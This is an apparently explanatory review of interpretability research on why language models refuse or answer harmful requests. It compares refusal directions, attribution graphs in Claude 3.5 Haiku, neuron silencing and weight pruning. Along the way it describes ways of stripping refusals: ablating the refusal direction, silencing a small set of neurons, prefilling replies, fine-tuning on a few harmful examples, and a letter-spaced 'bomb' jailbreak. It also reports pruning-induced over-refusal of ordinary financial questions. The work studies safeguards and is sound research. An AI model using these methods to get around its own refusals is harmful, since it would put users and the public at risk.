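If one quantity controls both refusal and compliance, we might expect equal pushes in opposite directions to change the refusal rate by similar amounts. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5 4B. Subtracting a fixed amount of the model's refusal direction from its activations on harmful-sounding requests lowered the refusal rate by 8.0 percentage points. Adding the same amount on neutrally worded requests raised it by 8.6 points. Pushes of the same size in random directions changed the rate by at most 2 points, so the effect did not come from disturbing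 the activations in general.

The two figures are close, but their margins of error are wide, about 4 to 12 points for the first and 4 to 13 for the second. Larger pushes produced less even results. Across eight models, subtracting the direction lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points, and adding it raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. So subtraction had at least twice the effect of addition in the model where addition raised refusal by only 4 points, and a smaller effect than addition in the model where addition raised it by 39. These differences don't rule out a single switch, because the effect of a push depends on where each request starts.

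### Several directions that each work

Arditi and colleagues showed that a direction with both effects exists, but there may be others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They adjusted a direction step by step, instead of subtracting averages, until it met two conditions. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

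They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from a set of basis directions *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>N</sub>, all at right angles to one another, and includes every mixture of them with no negative amounts:

*r* = *λ*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *λ*<sub>N</sub>*b*<sub>N</sub>, with every *λ*<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

With two basis directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and every direction within that quarter should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but more of the directions worked poorly as the dimensions increased, especially in smaller models.

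Directions at right angles may still belong to one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction that controlled refusal and was at right angles to the difference in means, but removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed and still controlled refusal, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had more effect than removing one, which suggests that they contribute separately.

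This result counts against a single mechanism, but the method limited what Wollschläger and colleagues could find. They adjusted every direction to produce the same target replies, which they had generated with the original difference-in-means direction. They note that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also accepted only directions that could both cause and prevent refusals, so they could not have found a mechanism that does only one.

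The forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* also describes two nearly perpendicular directions that control refusal in small models, each for a different category of harm. One seems to combine detection of the harm category with the wording of the refusal, while the other is mostly about wording. The researchers say they cannot yet prove that directions with different geometry have different causes.

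### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. A user may ask a text-only model for a drawing, or leave out information the model needs. Joad and colleagues computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 types of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as a person.

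They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime had a similarity of 0.92, and those for general safety and incomplete requests had a similarity of 0.13. Directions from different samples of the same type had an average similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling error can't explain these gaps. If anything, the method made the types look more alike, since most of the directions came from subtracting an average over the same pool of harmless requests.

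Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the model generated its replies to their 200 test requests. The results were nearly the same whichever direction they used. Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse, but also at least 93% of the harmless ones. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and no direction gave a much better trade-off. However, with nearly every request refused, the directions had little room to differ. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left both rates at about 50%, where they had started.

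The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. Joad and colleagues took harmful requests that Gemma already refused and classified its replies after adding each direction. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, every reply cited what an AI cannot do. With the general safety direction, every reply cited harm, law or ethics. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of replies treated the request as unclear, though nothing was missing from it. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B.

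Removal gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction from three models and tested them on requests chosen because Gemma normally refused them. Gemma then refused hardly any requests involving hate speech or crime, but it still refused 34% to 45% of those in the four non-safety categories. Llama and Qwen mostly showed the same pattern and still refused roughly 30% to 50% of non-safety requests, but for incomplete requests the rate was only 11% in Llama and 15% in Qwen. These two figures are harder to interpret because Llama and Qwen may not have refused all of the requests before the removal.

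Adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse almost everything, but removing any one of them turned at most 14% of its refusals into answers. Removing even the general safety direction turned only about 2% into answers, while removing a direction from another selection of prompts in the same dataset turned most of them into answers. A model therefore doesn't always need a direction to refuse, even if adding that direction causes refusals, and whether a switch appears to work both ways can depend on small choices about which prompts to use.

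### What the averages leave mixed together

The groups in the usual subtraction differ in both the subject of the request and the model's response, so Joad and colleagues also tried other groups. When they compared refused harmless requests with answered harmless ones, so that only the response differed, the resulting direction had a similarity of 0.10 to the usual one. The similarity was 0.47 when they compared refused and answered harmful requests.

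If the usual direction represented refusal alone, all three comparisons should have produced roughly the same direction. Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests rather than a general refusal axis, which fits other evidence that models represent harmfulness along a separate direction. The comparison between refused and answered harmless requests is the least certain of the three, because its direction varied more from sample to sample.

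*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with questions that a model declined because it might not know the answer. A probe trained on Qwen3 1.7B mainly detected the phrase that opened most of these refusals, "As of my knowledge cutoff". The difference in means instead picked up the question's topic and how recent its subject was. A difference in means captures whatever differs on average between two groups, and the label "refusal" may describe only part of that.

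### Refusing for lack of knowledge

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by matching their requests closely. They wrote 213 sets of four requests. In a set about finding phone numbers, for example, one request might ask for the number of someone who doesn't exist, so the model should say it doesn't know. Another might ask for a real person's private number, which the model should refuse to give in order to protect privacy. The other two would be similar requests that the model can answer. They kept only sets in which all six of their models refused the first two requests and answered the others.

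For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the activations for the answerable version from those for the refused one and averaged the results. At the layer where the knowledge and safety directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. Son and colleagues also measured how much of each direction lay along the line halfway between them, and got 0.92 to 0.95. This figure sounds like stronger evidence of a common mechanism than it is, because it follows from the cosine:

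shared part = √((1 + cosine) / 2)

The two directions agree substantially but not completely, with a cosine of 0.75. The cosine is a better measure of their agreement than the shared part, which is 0.94 here but would be 0.71 even for two directions at right angles.

The overlap was also uneven. A probe trained to tell safety refusals from their answerable versions was 80% to 86% accurate at the same task on knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a mechanism common to both kinds first determines that the model will refuse, and the model's last layers then specify the reason. On their account, a probe trained on safety refusals transfers better because those refusals rely more on the shared mechanism.

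The angle between two directions is the same whichever one we start from, so it can't explain the uneven transfer. The cause might be a greater reliance on the common part, as Son and colleagues propose, or where each probe places its dividing line. Either way, the asymmetry is between two reasons for refusing. We can infer little from it about the asymmetry between refusing and answering, because the data contain no harmful request that a model answered. To test how the directions affected the models' replies, Son and colleagues added them to answerable requests, which usually produced more refusals. They did not test whether removing the directions would stop refusals.

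### One control, several causes

A small model with two separate causes of refusal can reproduce most of these findings. Suppose it has two internal signals, *a* and *b*, and refuses when *a* + *b* is above 2. Requests about fraud set *a* to 3, requests about weapons set *b* to 3, and harmless requests leave both at zero.

If half the harmful examples concern fraud and half concern weapons, their average is (1.5, 1.5), and the difference in means is also (1.5, 1.5). Adding this difference to a harmless request raises the sum of the two signals to 3, so the model refuses. Removing its direction from a fraud request turns (3, 0) into (1.5, −1.5), which sums to zero, so the model answers. The same happens with a weapons request. A researcher would find, as Arditi and colleagues did, one direction that causes refusal when added and prevents it when removed, even though fraud and weapons cause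 refusals through different signals in this example.

Now suppose the researcher uses only fraud examples. The difference in means is (3, 0), and adding it still makes the model refuse harmless requests. But removing it doesn't stop the model from refusing weapons requests, much as removing Gemma's safety direction didn't stop it from refusing many incomplete requests. The model would also still refuse a request about both subjects, at (3, 3), if only one of the two signals were removed.

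The symmetric view is therefore right about control. In many models, one well-chosen direction is enough to produce refusals and to prevent most safety refusals, and several different directions have nearly the same effect when added. But this doesn't show that refusals have one cause. "The projection was high" correctly explains a refusal in the small model, but it leaves out whether fraud or weapons raised the projection, which a developer would need to know to correct over-refusal about one subject.

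The small model has a single control, but it is also asymmetric. A high value on one of its two signals can explain a refusal, but the model answers only when neither is high.

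## The view that answering is the default and refusal a gate

On this view, a model answers any request unless something triggers a refusal, such as an internal sign that the request is harmful. We would then explain a refusal by its trigger, and an answer by the absence of one. Refusal works as a gate, which blocks an answer or lets it through but doesn't produce it. The small model with separate signals for fraud and weapons behaves this way. Whether real models do depends on what triggers their refusals.

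### From a particular harm to a refusal

The most detailed account of a trigger comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable copy of the model, in which 30 million features stand in for its neurons, and used it to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features active on one prompt and how strongly each influenced the others and the next token. Where the copy fails to match the original, the graph contains "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases are among those successes. The researchers checked the main links by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

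In one case, a user asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product alone, but the two together release a toxic gas, so it refuses. Its refusals usually begin "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from the word "I" and found this chain:

1. Features for words such as "bleach", "ammonia" and "cleaning" become active.
2. They activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals.
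3. The danger features activate a group of features for harmful requests in general.
4. This group activates features for refusing, which make "I" the likely first word.

Lindsey and colleagues then examined connections between features across many prompts. The features that feed the general harmful-request group mostly represent particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, and respond mainly to the kind of text used in pretraining. The general group responds mainly to chats in which a user asks for something harmful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining and that later training connects them to a general signal that triggers refusal, which would explain how a single control over refusal can have several causes.

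Suppressing different groups of features stopped the refusal each time, but with different results:

| Features suppressed | What Haiku wrote |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests in general | Something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Chat between a user and an assistant | An immediate warning not to mix the two |

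The gate view predicts the first result, in which removing the trigger was enough to make Haiku write the advertisement. In the other two cases, the features for the danger were still active and Haiku warned the user. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports something similar in Gemma 2 9B, where removing parts of the refusal direction often led the model to change the subject or reframe the request. In one test on harmful requests, formal refusals fell from 100% to 75% of replies, but only 10% of replies were neither refusals nor deflections. The absence of a refusal trigger may therefore explain why a model didn't refuse without explaining why it answered in full.

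### Questions of fact, where declining is the default

Lindsey and colleagues found the opposite for questions of fact, where declining to answer is the default. They asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, and it replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. Features that respond to almost any chat between a user and an assistant activate this group directly, so it is on unless something turns it off. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further.

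When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated a group of "known answer" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

Interventions mostly confirmed this account. Haiku normally began its reply about Batkin with the first word of a refusal 99.7% of the time. When Lindsey and colleagues boosted the "known answer" features, that rate fell to 9%, and "Chess" became the most likely reply at 51%. Boosting the "can't answer" features in the question about Jordan made a refusal more likely than "Basketball", by 54% to 34%. But boosting the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question didn't cause a refusal, and the successful interventions had to push features far beyond their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

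The same circuit can explain some invented answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku chose a famous one that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. In this case, the presence of a false sign that the model knew the answer explains why it answered.

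So the default depends on the kind of refusal:

| | Harmful requests | Questions of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Default in Haiku | Answer | Decline |
| What explains a refusal | Features for a harm set off the refusal features | Nothing inhibited the "can't answer" features |
| What explains an answer | Nothing set off the refusal features | "Known answer" features inhibited the "can't answer" features |

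Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for a general audience, describes refusing to answer as Claude's default. This finding is about factual questions, and an auditor who applied it to harmful requests would expect Haiku to be safer than it is.

Many harmful requests are also questions of fact. If both circuits act on such a request, Haiku should answer only when it recognises the subject and nothing triggers a safety refusal. A full explanation of a harmful answer would then include both the recognition and the absence of a trigger. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this combination.

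The two defaults can differ even if both kinds of refusal share some mechanisms. Son and colleagues found that the directions for knowledge and safety refusals overlap substantially, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports partly shared directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harm. In Haiku, the chat format is enough to activate refusal of a factual question, while a safety refusal also requires features that represent a harm.

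Studies of other models confirm that familiarity affects whether a model declines. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features for known and unknown names in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which was pretrained but not trained for chat. In the chat version, boosting the same "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question, while boosting the "known" feature only slightly reduced refusals.

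*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found stronger effects in both directions in the newer Gemma 4 12B. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known people from 24% to 100%, and steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure real people from 81% to zero. These results don't show whether refusal is the default and familiarity turns it off, as in Haiku, or answering is the default and unfamiliarity triggers refusal.

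Even in Haiku, a specific trigger can make the model decline a factual question. In the August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar describes telling Haiku that it was a preschool student and asking for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know, though it answers correctly without the role. Features for role-playing a child had boosted the "I don't know" response, and a feature for hard problems also contributed. In the same role, Haiku did answer when the number was 25.

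### When the trigger is not the obvious one

A refusal can be hard to explain, even though it should have a trigger to find and so may look easier to explain than an answer. In the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a failed jailbreak that spelled out "bomb" letter by letter and asked how to make one. Haiku refused, as it did when the request was plain. For the plain request, features for making a bomb had activated the harmful-request features. Chen and Lindsey found no sign of the bomb-making features in the failed jailbreak. Instead, the features for "bomb" activated the harmful-request features directly, and the word "make" played little part.

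If so, changing the word "make" should matter little. When the researchers replaced it with "detect", which made the request harmless, Haiku still refused, and its reply implied that the user had asked about creating explosives. But Haiku answered when they asked a plain question about detecting a bomb, with "bomb" spelled normally.

The subject of bombs can't alone have triggered the refusal, because one of the main "bomb" features was more active on the plain question that Haiku answered. When Chen and Lindsey traced the harmful-request features further back, they found mostly error nodes. They speculate that the spaced letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but have no direct evidence.

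The researchers were better able to explain why Haiku mentioned creating explosives. Once a reply has begun with a refusal, the model has to name something it would refuse to do for the sentence to be coherent. When they suppressed the refusal features at that point, the sentence continued with "bomb detection", which was what the user had asked about. The reason a model gives for refusing may therefore come from the reply's opening words rather than from whatever triggered the refusal.

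Another weakness of attribution graphs is that they include only active features. They can show what triggered a refusal, but when a model answers, they can't show which inactive feature would have triggered a refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak that partly worked on Haiku, the graph could not show why no refusal circuit had activated, which they call a general shortcoming of the method. They could explain the answer about Michael Jordan because they had already learned from the question about Batkin which features to check.

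### Opening a refusal and completing it

If answering is the default and refusing the exception, we might expect a model to have an internal marker for refusals but none for answers. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei looked for both kinds of marker, using questions that a model might not be able to answer rather than harmful requests. Of 784 questions, Qwen3 1.7B answered 235 correctly and declined 147. It gave wrong answers, which Kazei calls confabulations, to the other 402. Every question it declined was about something after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

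Kazei steered the model along a refusal direction in its last layer, just before it began to reply. With the strongest steering, all 30 of the previously wrong replies in the test opened with the wording of a refusal, typically "As of". But only 30% were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Kazei got about the same rate by making the model start with those words, without changing its activations. The direction seems to control how the reply opens, while ordinary token-by-token generation determines whether the refusal continues. In Gemma 2 2B, moderate steering turned 30% to 40% of the replies into refusals, and very strong steering turned 87% into refusals.

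Pushing Qwen the other way turned up to 77% of its refusals into wrong answers, while at least 93% of its correct answers stayed correct. Removing a refusal rarely produced a correct answer.

Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 features. One of them was active in every refusal, and adding it made a refusal opener the most likely first word for all 30 wrongly answered questions. Kazei found no comparable feature for confabulation. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned the topic or phrasing of the question. Kazei concludes that Qwen tries to answer by default, and that this default produces a confabulation when the model lacks the fact.

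This is the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku for the same kind of question. It is also less certain, because it relies on failing to find a feature in one dictionary, which captured only about half of the variation in the activations.

Kazei suggests that training after pretraining determines which outcome is the default. Among questions about events after the cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of those it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen declined only about a third. Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they had been answering confidently but wrongly, and Qwen's developers describe no such step. This plausibly explains the different refusal rates. But the rates don't show whether Llama declines by default, because a model that answers by default could also decline this often if its trigger for refusing were very sensitive.

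### How few neurons carry the gate

If refusal is a gate added to a model that can already answer, removing it should take only a small change and leave the model's other abilities intact. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) tested this in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* with a method they call contrastive neuron attribution, which applies the difference in means to individual neurons, the small units that make up part of each layer. They silenced the 0.1% of neurons whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests.

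They tried this on eight chat models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Refusals of harmful requests fell by more than half in six of them, and by 36% and 44% in the other two. The models still wrote fluently, and their average score on a test of general knowledge stayed within a point of the original. Much of the refusal behaviour in these models therefore depends on a small set of neurons that they don't need for writing fluently.

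However, harmful content did not always increase much when refusals fell. The refusal rate averaged over the four Llama models fell from about 88% to 33%, but their scores on a separate test of harmfulness rose by an average of only 6%, compared with 31% for the four Qwen models. The refusal rates in a related experiment came from a keyword search, which can miss refusals. Some replies may also have been vague or unhelpful rather than refusals. Either way, the drop in refusals overstates how often these models gave harmful answers, especially for the Llama models.

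Herring and colleagues ran the same procedure on the base version of each model. Changing the selected neurons altered the topic or wording of the text but did not turn refusal on and off. They conclude that the base models already separate harmful from harmless requests in their late layers, and that later training turns this structure into a gate. *Model Neuroscience*, a summary from their employer, Nous Research, likewise describes training as connecting an existing structure to a gate.

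Their detailed results support only part of this conclusion. When they compared the 200 most important refusal neurons in the base and chat versions of two models, the versions shared only 17 in one model and 28 in the other. That is more than we would expect by chance, but training had replaced most of the neurons. The selected neurons do cluster in the late layers of both versions, but we can infer little about harm in particular from this, because the neurons for naming capital cities and for matching verbs to their subjects cluster there too.

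The evidence from features is better. In Haiku, features that respond to particular harms in ordinary text feed into the general harmful-request features. In Gemma 2 2B, features from the base model affect refusals in the chat model. Later training can apparently reuse distinctions from pretraining even if it changes most of the neurons involved.

### A default also has causes

One objection to the gate view is that the default also comes from training. Developers train chat models to answer requests, so "nothing stopped it" doesn't explain why the model was ready to answer. Herring and colleagues gave a base Llama model a question that its chat version refused. The base model had no refusal to remove, but it repeated the question instead of answering.

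The default can also change with the setting. When Lindsey and colleagues ran Haiku without its chat format, so that it simply continued a text, it completed a sentence about Michael Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". In the chat format, the same model declined to guess.

Defenders of the gate view can accept all this, because training can't explain why the same model answered one request and refused another. The objection matters more when we compare models. If one model answers a request that another refuses, the first may lack a trigger because its developers never trained it to refuse such requests, and the explanation "nothing stopped it" would leave out that cause.

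This view can also lead people to miss a cause within a single request. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared open questions about hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice versions from a standard safety test. Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when it usually refused the open ones, and its activations there also showed little of the usual refusal signal.

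When Epifantsev and colleagues silenced some of the attention heads that select the answer letter, the probability of a refusal opener rose from under 1% to about 5%. Silencing randomly chosen heads from the same layers had little effect. The change is small, and it was weaker in Qwen3 8B, but it suggests that choosing an answer competes with refusing. On the gate view, the model answered because nothing triggered a refusal. The refusal signal was missing, but partly because the process that produced the answer had kept it from forming.

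## The view that harmful answering has a mechanism of its own

A model that doesn't refuse still has to write the answer. Some researchers think that writing harmful content depends on parts of the model that ordinary answers hardly use. If so, the absence of a refusal only partly explains a harmful answer. Damaging those parts should then stop a model from giving harmful answers, even with its refusals disabled, without affecting its other abilities.

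### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, tested this on three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 2.5. They used pruning, a form of ablation that sets chosen weights to zero. To choose the weights, they took 412 harmful requests and had versions of the same models with refusals disabled write the answers. They then gave each weight *w* a score:

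*I* = *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

*L* is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the harmful answer. The derivative ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −*I*. If *I* is negative, the loss goes up, so the weight had been making the harmful answer more likely. A positive *I* means the weight had been making it less likely.

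Many of the weights that help to write harmful answers also help to write everything else. To spare these, Orgad and colleagues scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction is worth keeping. They pruned a weight only if it ranked high for harmful answers and didn't rank high for ordinary ones. Here is how four weights might fare, with invented scores:

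| Weight | Score on harmful answers | Size of score on ordinary answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | 1 | Pruned |
| B | −8 | 12 | Kept, because ordinary answers need it |
| C | +7 | 1 | Kept, because it works against harmful answers |
| D | −0.1 | 0.2 | Kept, because it hardly matters |

Some of the weights pruned using this score may suppress refusals rather than produce harmful content, because a weight that makes an apology less likely also makes a harmful answer more likely. The most informative tests are therefore those in which the model can't refuse.

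### What the models lost

Orgad and colleagues pruned about 0.0005% of each model's weights, or roughly 40,000 in a model with 8 billion. They scored replies from 0 to 1 with a classifier that gives low scores to both refusals and vague answers. To get past refusals, they used prefilling, writing the opening of the model's reply as if the model had agreed to help. On requests from the same collection as the pruning examples, Llama's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 and Qwen 14B's fell from 0.17 to almost zero. Both models still answered about 65% of trivia questions correctly, a loss of 4 percentage points.

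A harder test combined prefilling with the removal of weights that support refusal. On the same collection, pruning the weights linked to harmful answers still cut all three models' harmfulness scores by 82% to 95% and lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 5 points. The results were weaker on requests from a different collection, where Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35 and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The pruned weights therefore matter a great deal for harmful answers, but at least two of the models could still produce a fair amount of harmful content without them.

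The pruned models often wrote fragments or repeated themselves when pushed to give a harmful answer. When asked about identity theft, Llama wrote "not safe, legal, and healthy topic". The pruned models' answers to trivia questions remained as coherent as before, so pruning had not damaged their writing in general.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether pruning carries over from one kind of harm to another. They selected weights using one category of request, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech, excluding requests that belonged to both. Harmful answers fell substantially in every combination. Lindsey and colleagues had found that features for many particular dangers feed a general signal for harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The pruning results suggest that producing harmful answers also relies on something shared across kinds of harm.

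That general mechanism doesn't cover all bad behaviour. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, sometimes starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for harmful answers before such training, this reduced the effect only occasionally. Pruning weights they had selected using the bad advice itself reduced it much more.

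### Controls and side effects

Orgad and colleagues also pruned randomly chosen weights, matched to the original ones in number, size and location, and found almost no change in harmful answers or general ability. In another test, they spared the top-ranked weights and pruned the next-ranked ones. This reduced harmful answers, but by less than pruning the top-ranked weights, especially in the Qwen models with refusals disabled. In Llama, it also did more damage to instruction following. The ranking therefore identifies weights that matter for harmful answers, but no sharply bounded set of weights is solely responsible for them.

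Another control tested whether pruning would remove other abilities as cleanly as it removed harmful answering. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights most important for answering trivia questions, harmful answers declined roughly in step with trivia accuracy. They conclude that factual knowledge isn't separable in this way. But harmful answers also need facts, so trivia is especially hard to separate from them. Other abilities were separable in the same study. Pruning the weights for explaining why a request is harmful ruined Llama's explanations but left its trivia accuracy almost unchanged.

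Researchers can also fail to separate two abilities because of what they remove. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small networks on several tasks, including responding in the opposite direction to a signal and judging which of two signals was stronger. In one type of network, they couldn't impair these two tasks separately by removing neurons, but they could by removing combinations of activity spread across many neurons. Factual knowledge might likewise be separable by some method other than pruning single weights.

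As a side effect, pruning made models refuse or apologize more often when harmless requests were close to subjects they learn to refuse. Orgad and colleagues wrote ordinary questions about financial advice, a field that also includes requests models should decline, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2% of the ordinary questions before pruning and 70% after. The two Qwen models rarely refused. They began 73% and 46% of their replies with an apology, which neither had done before pruning, but usually went on to answer.

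### A product of safety training

If harmful answering had its own mechanism from the start, researchers should be able to find it in models that have only been pretrained. Orgad and colleagues looked for it at successive training stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than 5 points.

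| Training stage | Prefilling only | Prefilling with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 37% | Not tested |
| Later pretraining | 46% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70% | Not tested |
| Instruction tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After instruction tuning, pruning seemed to work well, but much of the effect disappeared once the model couldn't refuse, because pruning had mostly strengthened refusals. Pruning impaired harmful answers themselves to a similar extent only after preference training. The final stage, in which the model learns from rewards, added no clear further effect. If we allow a loss of 10 points of trivia accuracy, the last two stages reach 94% and 96%, but this model answers only about 45% of the questions correctly, so it would lose more than a fifth of its correct answers.

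Other models mostly fit the same pattern. With prefilling alone, and the same 5-point limit, pruning cut harmfulness by 92% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and by 48% in the base version. With refusals disabled, pruning cut harmfulness by only 12% in a Mistral chat model that had no explicit safety training. The base versions of Qwen are an exception, with a cut of about 93%. Before pruning, they refused or gave warnings in 40% to 48% of their replies, so their pretraining data probably included examples of refusals.

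These comparisons don't isolate preference training as the cause, because the stages also differ in their data and in how much training came before. Orgad and colleagues say a more controlled study is needed. But the results suggest that a separate mechanism for harmful answers is largely a by-product of teaching models to avoid them. A base model seems to write harmful text with much the same weights as any other text. Safety training teaches the model to treat some answers differently, and the weights behind those answers become easier to separate from the rest. Model size also matters. Orgad and colleagues couldn't make this separation in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and they made it most cleanly in the largest models.

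### Refusing and producing come apart

Neuropsychologists use double dissociation to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example. Damage to Broca's area impairs speaking, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. If brain damage only ever impaired speaking, speaking might simply be the harder task, and any damage might affect it first. Patients who can speak but have trouble understanding speech rule out that explanation.

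Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pruned weights for refusal in one experiment and weights for harmful answers in another:

| Model and weights pruned | Refusal rate | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 85% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers | 99% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal | 6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, none | 100% | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, harmful answers | 100% | 0.00 |
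| Qwen 2.5 14B, refusal | 4% | 0.78 |

The harmfulness scores come from prefilled replies, except for models with refusal pruned, which answered harmful requests without a prefill. Pruning the weights for harmful answers left refusal intact, and models could still give harmful answers after the weights for refusal were pruned. The two sets of weights hardly overlapped. Refusal was also easier to locate, since pruning a narrow band of layers removed it, while the weights for harmful answers were spread more widely.

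The pruned models could still recognise and explain harm, because those abilities rely largely on other weights. Llama still identified nearly all harmful requests as harmful, and Qwen 14B identified 90%. A judge model's ratings of their explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen. Llama also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. These results needed prefilling, because the pruned models otherwise refused nearly every request for an explanation, which might have led a user to conclude that the knowledge was gone.

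After training on just 30 harmful examples, the pruned models recovered much of their ability to give harmful answers, which is more evidence that the knowledge survived. Their answers were often less useful than those from unpruned models given the same training, with numbered steps like a real answer but little that anyone could act on.

Pruning refusal was less selective, as it also damaged the models' explanations of harm. Llama tended to answer the harmful request when asked only to explain what was wrong with it. After more destructive pruning, Qwen 14B explained that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. Refusing and explaining harm therefore seem to depend on each other more than producing harmful content depends on either.

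Critics of double dissociation have shown that it can appear in a network without separate modules. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a 1995 model by the psychologist David Plaut, in which one network learned the meanings of both concrete and abstract words. Concrete words have more features of meaning, so they relied more on one set of connections, while abstract words relied more on another. Damage to either set did more harm to the words that relied on it more, though the network used both sets for both kinds of word. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that if researchers damage a single-mechanism network many times, chance alone will produce some cases that look like each half of a double dissociation.

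Chance is unlikely to explain the pruning results, because pruning random weights had no effect and the pattern appeared in more than one model. Plaut's example is harder to dismiss. The pruned weights may contribute to other answers too, but less than to harmful ones. The increase in refusals of ordinary financial questions suggests this, because it shows that pruning affected more than harmful content.

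### A causal study that points to a gate

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, also looked for the causes of harmful answers, but came to a different picture. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differed by a few words, such as tutorials on making a bomb and making a book. They then used activation patching to copy part of the model's activity from the harmless request into the harmful one, and measured how far the probabilities of the next token moved:

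effect = *d*(harmful, harmless) − *d*(patched, harmless)

Here *d* is the total difference between two sets of probabilities. If *d* between the harmful and harmless requests is 1.2 before patching and 0.9 after, the effect is 0.3, and the patched component accounts for part of the difference. If patching increases *d*, the effect is negative.

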